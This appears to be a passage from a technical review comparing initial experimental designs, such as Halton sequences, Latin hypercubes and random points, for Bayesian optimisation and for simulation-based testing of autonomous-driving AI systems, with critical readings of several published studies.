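Halton designs also came first on more problems than any other arrangement at every initial share except 100%. That count probably overstates their advantage. An ordinary Halton sequence involves no randomness, so Bossek and colleagues ran each Halton strategy only five times per problem, varying only the optimiser's random choices. For each of the other arrangements, they drew five designs and ran each one five times, for a total of 25 runs. A median of five runs varies more than a median of 25, so it is more likely to come first by chance.

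For a rough estimate of the effect's size, suppose that all four arrangements are equally good and that single-run results are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The median of 25 runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.25s, and the median of five runs about 0.54s. The five-run median would be the best of the four 36% of the time, and each of the others 21% of the time. The five-run median would also be the worst 36% of the time, but a count of wins doesn't include that.

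The real runs were not independent, because all five Halton runs on a problem shared one set of initial points. This sharing had a large effect on function 12, a narrow curved valley. In two dimensions with a budget of 128, the first 39 Halton points happened to include one with a gap of 24.9 to the optimum, and the 89 adaptive tests that followed did not improve on it. The best median for any other arrangement was 58.6, from a Latin hypercube on 10% of the budget. Still, 126 of the 800 individual runs on this problem beat 24.9.

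Each larger Halton design contains the smaller ones, so every Halton strategy with an initial share of 30% or more received the same lucky point in every run. Bossek and colleagues also used only one version of each function, although the benchmark can shift and rotate its functions. A slight shift of the valley might have made the lucky point ordinary. Testing several versions of each function, or randomly scrambling the Halton sequence, would have averaged out this luck.

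The best median is stronger evidence than the number of wins because it reflects bad results as well as good ones, across 600 problems with budgets up to 256, so luck should largely cancel out. But the lead was small, and the arrangement mattered less as the number of dimensions grew. The experiment gives good grounds for thinking that Halton points are no worse than the usual alternatives, though the evidence that they are better is weak.

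Other comparisons also found small differences. Brockhoff and colleagues saw no significant difference between Latin hypercubes and uniform random points. Becker and colleagues tested random, Latin hypercube and Sobol' designs on problems from the tuning of machine-learning models. They used a scale on which random search scores 0 with the same budget and 1 with a million tests. On numerical problems, their final configuration used random initial points. Replacing these lowered the score by 0.02 with a Latin hypercube and by 0.01 with Sobol' points, and the score's standard deviation was 0.01.

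The size of the initial design mattered about as little. Raising its share of the budget from 5% to 10% lowered the score by 0.03, and raising it to 25% lowered the score by 0.01. Using random search to maximize the acquisition function lowered the score by 0.20. For problems of this kind, a tester would gain more from choosing the adaptive tests carefully than from refining the initial design.

On problems that had both numerical and categorical parameters, random points beat Latin hypercubes by 0.04 and Sobol' points by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Tests of AI systems often have categorical parameters too, such as the type of road user or the language of a prompt, and evenness is harder to define for these parameters.

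### Why a single first test can be wasteful

Cheon and colleagues found a cost to starting too small. They measured the total number of tests that a search needs to find the best point,

C(n₀) = n₀ + E[T(n₀)]

where n₀ is the number of random initial tests and E[T(n₀)] is the average number of adaptive tests that follow. In one experiment, they drew a function from a Gaussian process on a three-dimensional grid of 1,331 points and gave the surrogate model the exact kernel that had generated it. Expected improvement chose the adaptive tests. They repeated the search 100,000 times for each n₀ from 1 to 35.

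The search took about 94 tests in total on average when it began with one initial test, 76.4 when it began with 16, and about 81 when it began with 35. Testing the grid in random order would take 666 on average. The number of adaptive tests kept falling as initial tests were added, from 93 to about 60 and then 46. An extra initial test lowers the total only if it saves more than one adaptive test. Each extra one saved about 2.2 adaptive tests on average between 1 and 16 initial tests, but only about 0.8 between 16 and 35.

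Cheon and colleagues attribute this curve to the fact that many acquisition functions are known to explore the boundary of the space first. After a few tests, uncertainty is greatest at the points farthest from all of them, which in a box are usually the corners. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty will therefore choose one corner after another for the next tests. A badly fitted surrogate model cannot explain the curve, because the model had the correct kernel.

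This can happen even when the differences in uncertainty are tiny. Suppose the first test of the driving system is at the centre of the square and the length-scale is 0.2. The predicted variance is then 99.8% of its starting value at the middle of an edge and over 99.99% at a corner. This difference doesn't matter in practice, but the rule still selects the highest value. A good first result, as in the earlier example, also pushes the search outwards.

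Tests at corners provide less information than tests elsewhere because more of their neighbourhood lies outside the space. In a square space, only a quarter of the region within one length-scale of a corner lies inside, and in a cube only an eighth. With ten parameters, the fraction is 1/1,024, and there are 1,024 corners. Scattered initial tests reduce uncertainty across the whole space, including near the corners, so there is less reason to test there in the adaptive phase.

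To check this, Cheon and colleagues plotted three searches that each began with one random test. The early adaptive tests went to distant corners, although the best point lay well inside the cube. They did not formally prove the explanation, but a further experiment supports it. When they replaced expected improvement with a version that also accounts for the value of the test after next, the curve became flatter, the best initial design shrank from 16 tests to 11, and the total cost fell to 72.9. One would expect these changes if the ordinary rule wastes tests by looking only one step ahead.

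Thompson sampling was the exception. At each step, it draws one random function that is plausible under the surrogate model and tests the point where that function is highest. That point is usually not a corner, because corners make up only a tiny part of the space (8 of the 1,331 grid points). The number of initial tests therefore made almost no difference. Thompson sampling performed worse overall than the other rules, but Cheon and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the problems they chose.

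How wasteful boundary tests are also depends on where the best point is. In the grid experiment it was in the interior, and Cheon and colleagues' other main test function, Ackley's function in four dimensions, has its optimum at the centre of the space. Boundary tests look most wasteful in cases like these. But the driving system may well behave worst when the sun is lowest and the pedestrian nearest, which is a corner of the square. A search that goes to the corners first would then find the failure sooner, and a tester who suspects such a case can include the corners in the initial design.

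On Ackley's function, replacing random initial points with evenly spaced ones, from a Latin hypercube or Sobol' sequence, consistently reduced the total number of tests by about 1.4 to 2, or 7% to 11%. With expected improvement and a kernel fitted to the data in the usual way, for example, the total was 20.7 tests from random points, 18.7 from a Latin hypercube and 18.5 from Sobol' points. The best number of initial tests was about three for all three arrangements. Cheon and colleagues expect that even spacing might also reduce the number of initial tests needed on harder problems, but they have not tested this, and they did not include Halton points.

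### A small start or a generous one?

Cheon and colleagues recommend a generously large initial design for testers who use a one-step rule such as expected improvement, while Bossek and colleagues favour a small one. The two recommendations are fairly close in number of tests. The best design in the grid experiment had 16 tests, about a fifth of the total, and Bossek and colleagues' best share, 10%, comes to 13 tests at a budget of 128. They did not try smaller shares, so their experiment could show the harm of starting with very few tests only at the lowest budgets, where 10% is two or four tests.

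The two studies also measured success differently. Bossek and colleagues fixed the budget and measured the best result at the end, while Cheon and colleagues let the search continue until it found the best point on a grid. With a fixed budget, a search can score well by finding a good point quickly and refining it, which favours starting adaptation early. A search that must find the best point eventually has to leave any lesser peak it reaches, and initial tests in other parts of the space help it do so.

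The advice to start with a generous number of tests is based mainly on one curve from the grid experiment. Starting with 35 tests instead of 16 added fewer than 5 tests to the total, while starting with only one added about 18. The function in that experiment was also rough, with a length-scale of only a tenth of each parameter's range. On Ackley's function, three initial tests were enough and a whole search took about 15 to 21, so a generous start could easily have added more tests than it saved. The rule of ten tests per parameter would have required 40 initial tests, about twice as many as the entire search took.

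A tester who knows little about the score function therefore has reason to avoid both very small and very large initial designs. Le Riche and Picheny's results suggest that a moderately oversized design does little lasting harm when the budget is fixed, since the design that used a quarter of the budget performed nearly as well as the smallest by the end. If the campaign might stop before its budget runs out, the smaller design is safer because early results still matter.

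These experiments all measured how quickly or closely a search approached one best value, not how many separate failures it found. Their results therefore apply most directly to campaigns looking for the worst behaviour. Campaigns with other goals may need more spread-out tests than these results suggest.

### What the rules give for 100 tests

The table applies the main rules to a campaign of 100 tests, rounding to whole tests.

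| Rule | 2 parameters | 10 parameters | 50 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random test (original SMAC) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre and four Sobol' points (Ax) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% of the budget (Becker and colleagues' default) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% of the budget (best median in Bossek and colleagues) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A third of the budget (older textbook advice) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| d + 4 (smallest design in Le Riche and Picheny) | 6 | 14 | 54 |
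| 2(d + 1) (smallest design in Brockhoff and colleagues) | 6 | 22 | 102 |
| 10d (Loeppky and colleagues) | 20 | 100 | 500 |

With two parameters, most of the rules give between 5 and 20 tests, and the experiments suggest that the exact number within that range makes little difference to the final result. For the driving campaign, even 20 initial tests would leave 80 for adaptation. A single initial test is harder to justify unless the tester uses Thompson sampling or has a good idea of where to start.

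With ten parameters, ten tests per parameter would use the whole budget and leave none for adaptation. This is sensible if the goal is a general map of the system's behaviour and the score function is smooth enough. The rules designed for optimisation mostly give between 5 and 22 tests, which are too few to cover a ten-dimensional space however they are arranged. This may be why Bossek and colleagues saw the differences between designs disappear.

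The ordinary Halton sequence also covers parameters with large bases poorly when there are few initial tests. The tenth parameter uses base 29, so ten tests leave about two-thirds of its range untested, and 13 tests, about 10% of a budget of 128, still miss the top 55%. Bossek and colleagues nevertheless found little difference between designs in ten dimensions, so the adaptive phase may have made up for much of the poor initial coverage.

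With fifty parameters, the rules range from 1 test to 500, and there is very little evidence for choosing among them. *BOCoDe* (2026), a collection of engineering benchmarks, includes one of the few direct comparisons at this scale. The comparison used an optimiser that searches within a limited region around its best result so far, on problems with 25, 59 and 100 parameters. The initial designs had 5, 10, 20, d or 2d points, where d is the number of parameters. Designs with 2d points matched or slightly beat those with d points on two of the three problems, and the best size varied from problem to problem. The paper found no agreed rule for how the initial design should grow with the number of parameters.

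With d = 50 parameters and a total budget of 100 tests, an initial design of d tests would use half the budget and one of 2d tests would use all of it, so neither is attractive. A design of 5 or 10 tests is far too small to estimate fifty separate length-scales. A tester would probably do better to reduce the number of parameters first, for instance by fixing those that seem least likely to matter.

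If all fifty parameters have to stay, the Halton sequence needs scrambling. Without it, the first ten values of the last parameter would all fall in the lowest 4.4% of its range. Even with scrambling, ten tests in fifty dimensions would be hard to tell apart from a random design.

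## What should the first tests be chosen to reveal?

Even coverage makes sense for a tester who wants good predictions everywhere and already knows the length-scale. But most testers have to estimate the length-scale from the first results, and evenly spread tests can be bad for that.

### How fast does the score change?

Two results help estimate the length-scale only if the tests are close enough for their scores to be correlated. A small maximin design excludes such pairs. For eight tests in the driving campaign's square, the best maximin design puts one test at each corner and one near the middle of each side. The 28 distances between tests take only four values: 12 pairs are 0.52 apart, 2 are 0.73 apart, 12 are 1 apart and 2 are 1.41 apart. If the length-scale is 0.1, even the closest scores have a correlation of about one in a million. The scores would also be almost uncorrelated if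 the length-scale were 0.05, so fitting the surrogate model to these eight results could not distinguish between the two length-scales.

Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, measured how much the choice of design affects length-scale estimates. They drew artificial functions of two to six parameters from Gaussian processes with known length-scales and sampled them with designs of 8 to 128 points. With up to five parameters, random points gave better estimates than maximin designs, and Latin hypercubes did about as well as random points. With six parameters, maximin designs did better than both. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the corners of the design space, which lie at more varied distances from one another as parameters are added.

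Zhang and colleagues then tried to beat random points by choosing the distances between tests directly. Making all distances equally common did worse than random. The random designs that gave the best estimates had many short and medium distances and very few long ones, so they aimed for a beta distribution of that shape. For eight tests in a square, the average distance in their target is 0.40, less than the smallest distance in the maximin design. To build the design, a computer starts from random points and proposes 100,000 replacements, one point at a time, keeping each only if it brings the distances closer to the target. A hybrid version does the same while keeping the points a Latin hypercube, so that each parameter stays well covered.

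The choice of first tests can still affect predictions after many more tests. In one experiment with two parameters, Zhang and colleagues ran eight initial tests and then 56 more, each at the point of greatest predicted uncertainty. Final predictions were much worse in campaigns that began with a maximin design or a Latin hypercube than in those that began with random or distance-distributed points. In the worst tenth of the Latin hypercube campaigns, the extra tests hardly helped. Widely spaced first tests had made the estimated length-scale too long. A long length-scale places the next tests at the boundary, where they add more long distances between tests. Re-estimating the length-scale after every test did not correct the problem.

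Expected improvement gave a similar ranking. On a wavy function of two parameters, with eight initial tests out of 25, random points beat the maximin design (p = 0.022), distance-distributed points beat random ones (p = 0.00008), and the hybrid design beat all three. Distance-distributed and hybrid designs also did best with three and four parameters. These p-values come from 1,000 repeats, so the differences are reliable but may be small. The function's optimum was at the centre of the space, and the eight-point maximin design has no test within 0.36 of the centre, so the positions of its points may have hurt it as much as the distances between them did.

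### Eight spread points or four pairs?

Suppose the tester of the driving system thinks the length-scale is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, and has eight tests to find out which. The average score and its variance are known, and there is no noise. The table compares the maximin design with two others, a grid and a set of pairs. The grid has four heights of the sun (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) at each of two pedestrian distances (1/4 and 3/4). The pairs use the same two distances, but with sun heights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

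| Eight tests | Distance between closest two | Chance of picking the right length-scale | Average variance removed if the length-scale is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin design | 0.52 | 52% | 53% |
| 4-by-2 grid | 0.25 | 73% | 65% |
| Four pairs | 0.10 | 81% | 63% |

With the maximin design, the tester can identify the length-scale only about as well as by chance. The pairs work better because the difference between two neighbouring scores is typically almost twice as large under the shorter length-scale. They provide almost as much coverage as the grid when the length-scale is 0.2, but when it is 0.1, the grid removes 24% of the variance and the pairs remove 21%. The maximin design is worst both at identifying the length-scale and at coverage, partly because half of its tests are at corners.

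The first eight Halton points are less spread out than the maximin design. Their closest two tests are 0.17 apart, and three of the 28 pairs are closer than 0.3. These near-repeats make a Halton sequence slightly wasteful for coverage, but they are of some use here. A tester who wants more of them could add a few tests right beside earlier Halton points. This is an inference from the example, and the closest design Zhang and colleagues tried is the hybrid design.

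In real campaigns, each parameter may have its own length-scale, so some pairs of tests must differ in the sun and others in the pedestrian's distance. Results may also be noisy, in which case two neighbouring tests may score differently because the function is rough or because the same test gives different results each time. Only repeating the exact same test can distinguish these causes.

Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, describe what happens when a rule chooses the first tests purely to learn such unknowns. It lines tests up along the axes to learn the length-scales, and may repeat a test exactly to learn the noise. Either way it can leave large regions untested. Their own method, HIPE, gives a set of first tests the value

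(expected fall in uncertainty about untested scores) + β × (information about the length-scales and noise)

where β measures how much knowing the length-scales and noise would help to predict untested scores. The tester can calculate all of this before seeing any result.

Hvarfner and colleagues at Meta compared starting designs in campaigns with just two rounds of tests. On noisy artificial functions with 24 tests per round, HIPE came first or second every time, while random points, Sobol' points and Zhang's hybrid design did noticeably worse. The hybrid probably did poorly in part because Zhang and colleagues had tuned it for a single length-scale shared by all parameters. HIPE's advantage was less clear with many parameters. It narrowly came first on a problem with 40 parameters, only two of which mattered much, and finished in the middle on a similar problem with 20. These results probably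 overstate how much a better starting design would help a tester who adapts after every test, because a campaign with only one adaptive round has little chance to correct a poor start.

Another analysis suggests that the tests' positions alone are a poor guide to whether the surrogate model will fit. Candelieri and Archetti (2026), in *Wasserstein-enabled characterization of designs and myopic decisions in Bayesian Optimization*, described each design with two Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of points must move to match another. The first compares the tests' positions with an even grid, and the second compares their scores with the best score found. Across 14 test functions of one or two parameters, the model's error rose with the second distance but not with the first. For Latin hypercubes, the correlation between the second distance and the error was 0.94 with one parameter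 and 0.88 with two.

Becker and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the geometry of the initial design affects later choices, but it supports that claim less than it seems to. The scores were not on a common scale, and a function with a wide range of values tends to have both a large second number and a large error, so part of the correlation may reflect units. The second number also correlated only weakly with the quality of the next test, at about −0.2 to −0.3. The safer conclusion is that a well-spread design does not guarantee a well-fitted model.

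### When no adaptation follows

Some testers run all their tests at once, for instance because they have many machines and little time. They then have no surrogate model to fit badly, and the length-scale no longer affects which tests they run. Most research on this one-shot search comes from neural network tuning, where each trial is an expensive training run.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found random trials more efficient than a grid, and noted that most of the settings they tuned did not matter much. A function that depends mainly on a few of its inputs is said to have low effective dimension. In the driving campaign, a 5-by-5 grid includes only five heights of the sun, so if the pedestrian's distance doesn't matter, 20 of the 25 tests are repeats. The first 25 Halton points use 25 different heights. On a scale from 0 to 1, every possible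 height is within about 0.06 of one of them, compared with 0.1 for the grid. The difference grows quickly with more parameters. A grid of 1,024 tests over ten parameters has two values of each, so if only two parameters matter, it covers only four different combinations of them.

*Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a guarantee. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst score found by the tests differs from the worst possible score by at most L times the covering radius. When only some parameters matter, the covering radius can be measured in those parameters alone. For n Halton points it then shrinks as n^(−1/k), where k is the number of parameters that matter, but for a grid it still shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is the total number of parameters. The guarantee for a Halton sequence is weaker if the important parameters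 have large bases, which is another reason to assign them small ones.

The gains over random search were uneven. Bousquet and colleagues recommend a Hammersley set with scrambled digits and a random shift (which moves every point by the same random amount and wraps them around at the edges). In 36 comparisons on language models of the time, with 20 trials each, it beat random search 22 times. A second random search would need about 57% more trials to win that often, but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and with 30 trials each method won 18 times. Plain Halton points won 19 of the 36 comparisons at 20 trials. The recommended set did clearly better than random search in other experiments, but Bousquet and colleagues prefer a Latin hypercube for fewer than about ten trials, which is the size of many initial designs in optimisation software.

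They also used scrambled Halton points as the first round of an adaptive search over 12 parameters, with 64 tests per round. After one round, the loss from random points was 1.00 to 1.47 times the loss from Halton points across seven test functions. After five rounds, the searches that started from random points had the lower loss on two of the seven.

Theory suggests that gains from space-filling designs will be modest. Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* that for Latin hypercubes and several other space-filling designs, the distance from the optimum to the nearest test shrinks at the same rate as for random points as tests are added, so spacing the tests evenly can reduce that distance only by a constant factor.

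Cauwet and colleagues gained more by giving up uniform coverage. Suppose the best point is normally distributed around the centre of the space, with variance 1 in each of d parameters. Its squared distance from the centre is then about d, while its squared distance from a point drawn at random from the same distribution is about 2d. The chance that a random test is closer than the centre to the best point falls exponentially as d grows. According to their formula, leaving out its lower-order terms, a set of random tests typically needs at least about 60 points with 50 parameters, or about 7,800 with 100, to beat a single test at the centre.

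That argument depends on knowing roughly where the optimum lies. On real tuning problems where it was unknown, Cauwet and colleagues got better results by pushing points towards the edges, because experts sometimes set the ranges too narrowly and the best values were then extreme. Failures may well occur at extreme values too, and low-discrepancy points tend to avoid the corners, which is another reason to add extreme settings by hand.

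Google's *Quasi-random search*, a page of its Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, recommends low-discrepancy points for exploring a tuning problem and Bayesian optimisation for exploiting what the exploration finds. Both implementations it links to generate Halton sequences. Most of its reasons have little to do with finding the best point sooner:

- Because no result influenced the choice of trials, the engineer can change the objective afterwards without running them again.
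- Another team can reproduce the search later with different software.
- If the best trial lies at the edge of the space, the range was probably too narrow. In an adaptive search, the same pattern might only mean that unlucky early trials led it away from the middle.
- Running many trials in parallel does not change which ones the search chooses.

These reasons also apply well to testing AI systems. If someone testing a language model replaces the model judge halfway through, they can regrade the stored responses to a fixed set of prompts. Regrading an adaptive campaign's responses is less satisfactory, because the old judge's mistakes influenced which prompts were tried. Google also reports anecdotally that adaptive methods rarely beat a quasi-random search with twice the budget when many trials run in parallel, but become much more attractive when trials can run one after another.

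### What each goal asks of the first tests

A tester who needs to find a single failure quickly depends most on the surrogate model's guidance and least on coverage. The first tests should include the settings that seem most dangerous, plus a few pairs of similar settings to keep the model's estimate of the length-scale from being badly wrong when the search starts to rely on it.

Testing more separate locations helps find more kinds of failure. Suppose a failure region is a disc of radius 0.1 whose centre could be anywhere in the square. The eight tests of the 4-by-2 grid have a 25% chance of hitting it, while the four pairs have a 20% chance. Pairs are reasonable if the adaptive phase will be long enough to make up for that lower initial chance, but a short campaign should spread its tests.

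The second test in a close pair adds little to an estimate of the failure rate. With a length-scale of 0.2, two tests 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88, so eight tests in four such pairs, placed at random, give about as much information about an average as 4.25 separate tests. If the tester computes the failure rate from the surrogate model instead of the raw results, the estimate also depends on the length-scale, which determines how far the model extends a failure beyond the point where a test found it.

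## Where have Halton sequences been used to test AI systems?

The clearest examples come from autonomous driving. A simulator or image generator turns a few parameters into a scene, so the tester can spread points over the ranges of those parameters, as in the invented pedestrian campaign. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021 and tested networks that are now obsolete. We can't infer much about current systems from the failures it found, but its comparisons between designs are still useful.

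### Blind spots in two car detectors

In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues tested SqueezeDet and YOLO, two neural networks that find cars in pictures. Each colour picture contained about 1.4 million numbers, far too many to cover evenly. They varied only three things: the car's sideways position, its distance and the contrast of the picture. For each combination of these, a generator pasted a Honda Civic onto a photograph of a country road and shrank it to match its distance.

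They ran both detectors on 1,000 images chosen with a Halton sequence and recorded two scores: the detector's confidence, and the overlap between the box it drew and the car's true bounding box. Plotting the scores against the car's position showed that SqueezeDet did badly with cars midway along the road on the right, while YOLO did badly with cars on the far left. The images were chosen without using any test results, so both detectors could be tested on the same set and their plots compared directly.

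Dreossi and colleagues argued that low-discrepancy points reveal isolated failures that random points would tend to miss, but they did not try random images. A blind spot filling 1% of the space would contain about ten of 1,000 random images, so random sampling would probably have found any blind spot that large too. They also described an adaptive search that uses a Gaussian process to predict the detector's score, then tests the image with the lowest plausible score. They gave no results for this search, so the paper does not show whether Halton images make good seeds.

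### Fourteen parameters and two conflicting results

The next year, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used a larger generator to find images for retraining SqueezeDet. The generator had 14 parameters, including the background, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the brightness. An image counted as a failure if the network's precision (the share of reported cars that were real) or recall (the share of real cars it found) was below 75%. For each of several sampling methods, they collected 1,500 failures, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing.

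Retraining on failures found by Halton sampling raised precision by an average of 16.1 percentage points and recall by 14.6. Retraining on failures found by random sampling raised them by 14.4 and 14.6. Cropping, flipping and blurring the original images, the usual way to enlarge a training set, added less than 5 points to each. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on failures, and the even spacing of Halton points added little.

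The paper's two measures of search speed conflict. In 10,000 tries, the Halton sequence produced 287 failures and random sampling produced 103. But finding one failure took an average of 92 seconds with Halton points and 30 seconds with random ones. If both figures are right, each Halton try took more than eight times as long as a random one, although a Halton point takes almost no time to compute. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the longer time to the extra tries that diversity requires, but in their results the Halton sequence needed fewer tries per failure.

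Even coverage does not easily explain the count of 287. Random images fail at a rate equal to the failure region's share of the space, here about 1%. After 10,000 tries, an even design should fail at nearly the same rate, but the Halton images failed at 2.9%. Either the two runs differed in some other way or the Halton points covered the space unevenly, which is a real possibility with 14 parameters. IDAES's *Halton Sampling*, a manual page for a process-engineering toolkit, limits the method to ten parameters because its performance degrades beyond that. Four of the 14 parameters were also choices from lists of backgrounds and car models, which have no natural order for a sequence to spread over.

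The most productive method in the comparison was adaptive. Dreossi and colleagues looked for features that recurred among failures from random sampling, such as certain car models and cluttered backgrounds, and restricted the generator to those features. The restricted generator produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, about three times as many as unrestricted random sampling.

### A sampler in a testing toolkit

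The same group at Berkeley built the Halton sampler into VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with AI components. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) divide its samplers into passive ones (Halton and random sampling), which don't use test results, and active ones (cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation), which do. They recommend passive samplers for collecting varied failures and active ones for quickly finding many similar failures. The toolkit thus offers Halton sampling as an alternative to adaptive search rather than as a first step before it.

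The driving examples in the 2019 paper used active or random sampling, not Halton sampling. In one, active sampling revealed that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested the Halton sampler in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. They ran it for 30 minutes on each of seven traffic scenarios, alongside the cross-entropy sampler and a new one based on a multi-armed bandit. The new sampler divides each parameter's range into intervals and favours those that have produced many failures or been tested few times.

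Halton sampling found the fewest failures of the three, as expected, because it never returns to a place where it has found one. Cross-entropy sampling found slightly more failures than the bandit sampler, but they were less varied. The bandit sampler has a small initial design too, because it must sample every interval of every parameter once before its formula works. Its first tests therefore cover each parameter's range evenly, as a Latin hypercube does.

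Unguided tests in simulation can also help choose which physical tests to run. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI's random sampling to run 1,294 simulations of a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. About 2% of the simulations were unsafe, and most of those formed one cluster. They used the results to choose seven settings to try with a real car and a dummy on a test track, where about 25 runs took about eight people a full day.

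Two of the seven settings had been unsafe in simulation. On the track, five of the eight runs of those two settings were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 runs of the other settings was unsafe. The simulated results were therefore a useful but noisy guide. Over five track runs of a single setting, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

### Halton seeds followed by local search

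Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, ran the most direct test of Halton points as seeds. Paracosm is a tool for building driving tests in a game engine. It picks the values of numerical parameters with a Halton sequence by default, and measures their coverage by dispersion, the volume of the largest box containing no test point. It picks categorical values at random and measures their coverage by the combinations tested.

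In the main example from Majumdar and colleagues, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car driven by a small neural network. The tests varied two parameters, the pedestrian's speed (2 to 10 metres per second) and the car's distance at that moment (30 to 60 metres). The researchers had trained the network on 403 recorded samples in which pedestrians always walked at 1 metre per second, so every test was outside its training conditions.

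The researchers ran six campaigns of 100 tests each. One used only random points and another used only Halton points. The other four began with 85 random or Halton points, took the five with the highest scores, and ran three steps of simulated annealing from each. Simulated annealing makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it escape a local peak. One search objective was to maximise the car's speed at collision. The other scored collisions as zero and near misses highly, to find new failures close to tests that had almost failed.

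| Initial tests | Adaptive tests | Dispersion | Failures | Fastest collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | None | 0.092 | 7% | 10.5 m/s |
| 100 Halton | None | 0.041 | 10% | 11.3 m/s |
| 85 random | 15, seeking faster collisions | 0.109 | 13% | 11.1 m/s |
| 85 Halton | 15, seeking faster collisions | 0.043 | 20% | 11.9 m/s |
| 85 random | 15, starting from near misses | 0.126 | 13% | 10.5 m/s |
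| 85 Halton | 15, starting from near misses | 0.043 | 13% | 11.4 m/s |

The Halton campaigns left smaller gaps and found at least as many failures every time. However, each row is a single campaign, and there is reason to doubt that Halton points find more failures without adaptation. Each point of a randomly scrambled Halton sequence is as likely to land in the failure region as a random test, so both designs have the same expected number of failures, whatever the shape of the region. Spacing tests evenly can still make the number of failures found more predictable and change the chance of missing a small cluster.

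An unscrambled sequence like the one in Paracosm can still do unusually well or badly on a particular problem by chance. The gap between 10% and 7% could easily be due to chance, since if failures fill 10% of the square, a random campaign of 100 tests will find seven or fewer about 21% of the time.

A second experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Majumdar and colleagues widened both parameter ranges and compared the designs at four sizes, again without adaptive tests.

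| Tests | Failures, Halton | Failures, random | Dispersion, Halton | Dispersion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 6% | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 8% | 6% | 0.041 | 0.105 |
| 200 | 8% | 7% | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| 400 | 8.25% | 8.75% | 0.011 | 0.025 |

The difference in failures shrinks as tests are added, and at 400 tests the random design finds slightly more. If the true share is 8.25%, every random result in the table is within one standard deviation of it. The table is better read as showing that the Halton points gave a good estimate of the failure region's size after only 50 tests. Majumdar and colleagues instead read it as showing that Halton sampling reveals more failures, especially in small campaigns.

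Halton sampling covered the space better than random sampling, but its advantage did not grow with more tests. Dispersion fell by a factor of about eight for both methods between 50 and 400 tests. Random sampling needed roughly twice as many tests as Halton sampling to leave equally small gaps.

Adaptation seems to have mattered more than the choice of seeds. An ordinary Halton sequence always begins with the same 85 points, and all 100 points produced only ten failures. If the simulator gives the same result each time, the first 85 points produced at most ten failures, so at least ten of the 15 adaptive tests in the most successful campaign must have failed. But that search started from the fastest collisions, so many of its failures were probably close copies of known ones. Starting from near misses avoids some of this repetition, and the two kinds of seeds tied at 13% when the search did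 so.

The lead of 20% over 13% is weak evidence for Halton seeds. Even if all the tests were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The adaptive tests were not independent, because each group of three shared a starting point. Majumdar and colleagues also put 85% of their budget into the initial design and did not try a smaller share. In Bossek and colleagues' optimisation experiments, 10% did best.

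An even design can also reveal failures without any adaptation. In another example, the same kind of network had to follow another car, and the tests varied the starting gap, the other car's top speed and colour, the fog and the number of lanes. The 100 tests produced 14 collisions and 16 stalls, in which the car hardly moved. Most of the collisions happened in the lighter half of the fog range, while 15 of the stalls happened in the denser half. A search that scored only collisions would probably have done little further testing in dense fog, and could easily have missed the stalls.

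### What driving tests start from now

Simulated driving tests can still often be described by a set of parameters, each with a range. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes three types of scenario: a functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value. A Halton sequence is one way to choose those values from the ranges. The test can still have parameters to vary when AI helps write the scenario. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an AI model writes the simulator code, and the tester then varies positions, speeds, weather and road friction.

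Recent overviews emphasise other ways of choosing the values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that first picks combinations of parameter intervals and then draws random values within them, often according to how common they are on real roads. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that testers use random-walk sampling and tree search to look for rare failures when simulation requires few resources. *Search Techniques*, part of the documentation for the VerifAI toolkit, still lists Halton sampling as an option.

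The closest recent equivalent to Halton seeding uses a Latin hypercube. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner that has to follow or overtake a slower car on a two-lane road. They used five initial points per parameter, the most recommended by a rule of thumb of two to five, and then chose further tests with a Gaussian process. They name Sobol' points, grids and random points as alternatives to the Latin hypercube.

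With three parameters, they first ran a full grid of 1,331 simulations to learn where the failures were. In 56 of them the car left the road, and in 52 the planner could find no valid path from the start. They then ran sets of ten searches, each with 15 seeds and at most 150 tests in all. Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure in every search. A greedier rule, which tests the point that seems most likely to score worse than any so far, missed one kind of failure in five of ten searches when the score was the car's sideways movement, and in two of ten when the score was whether the planner found a path.

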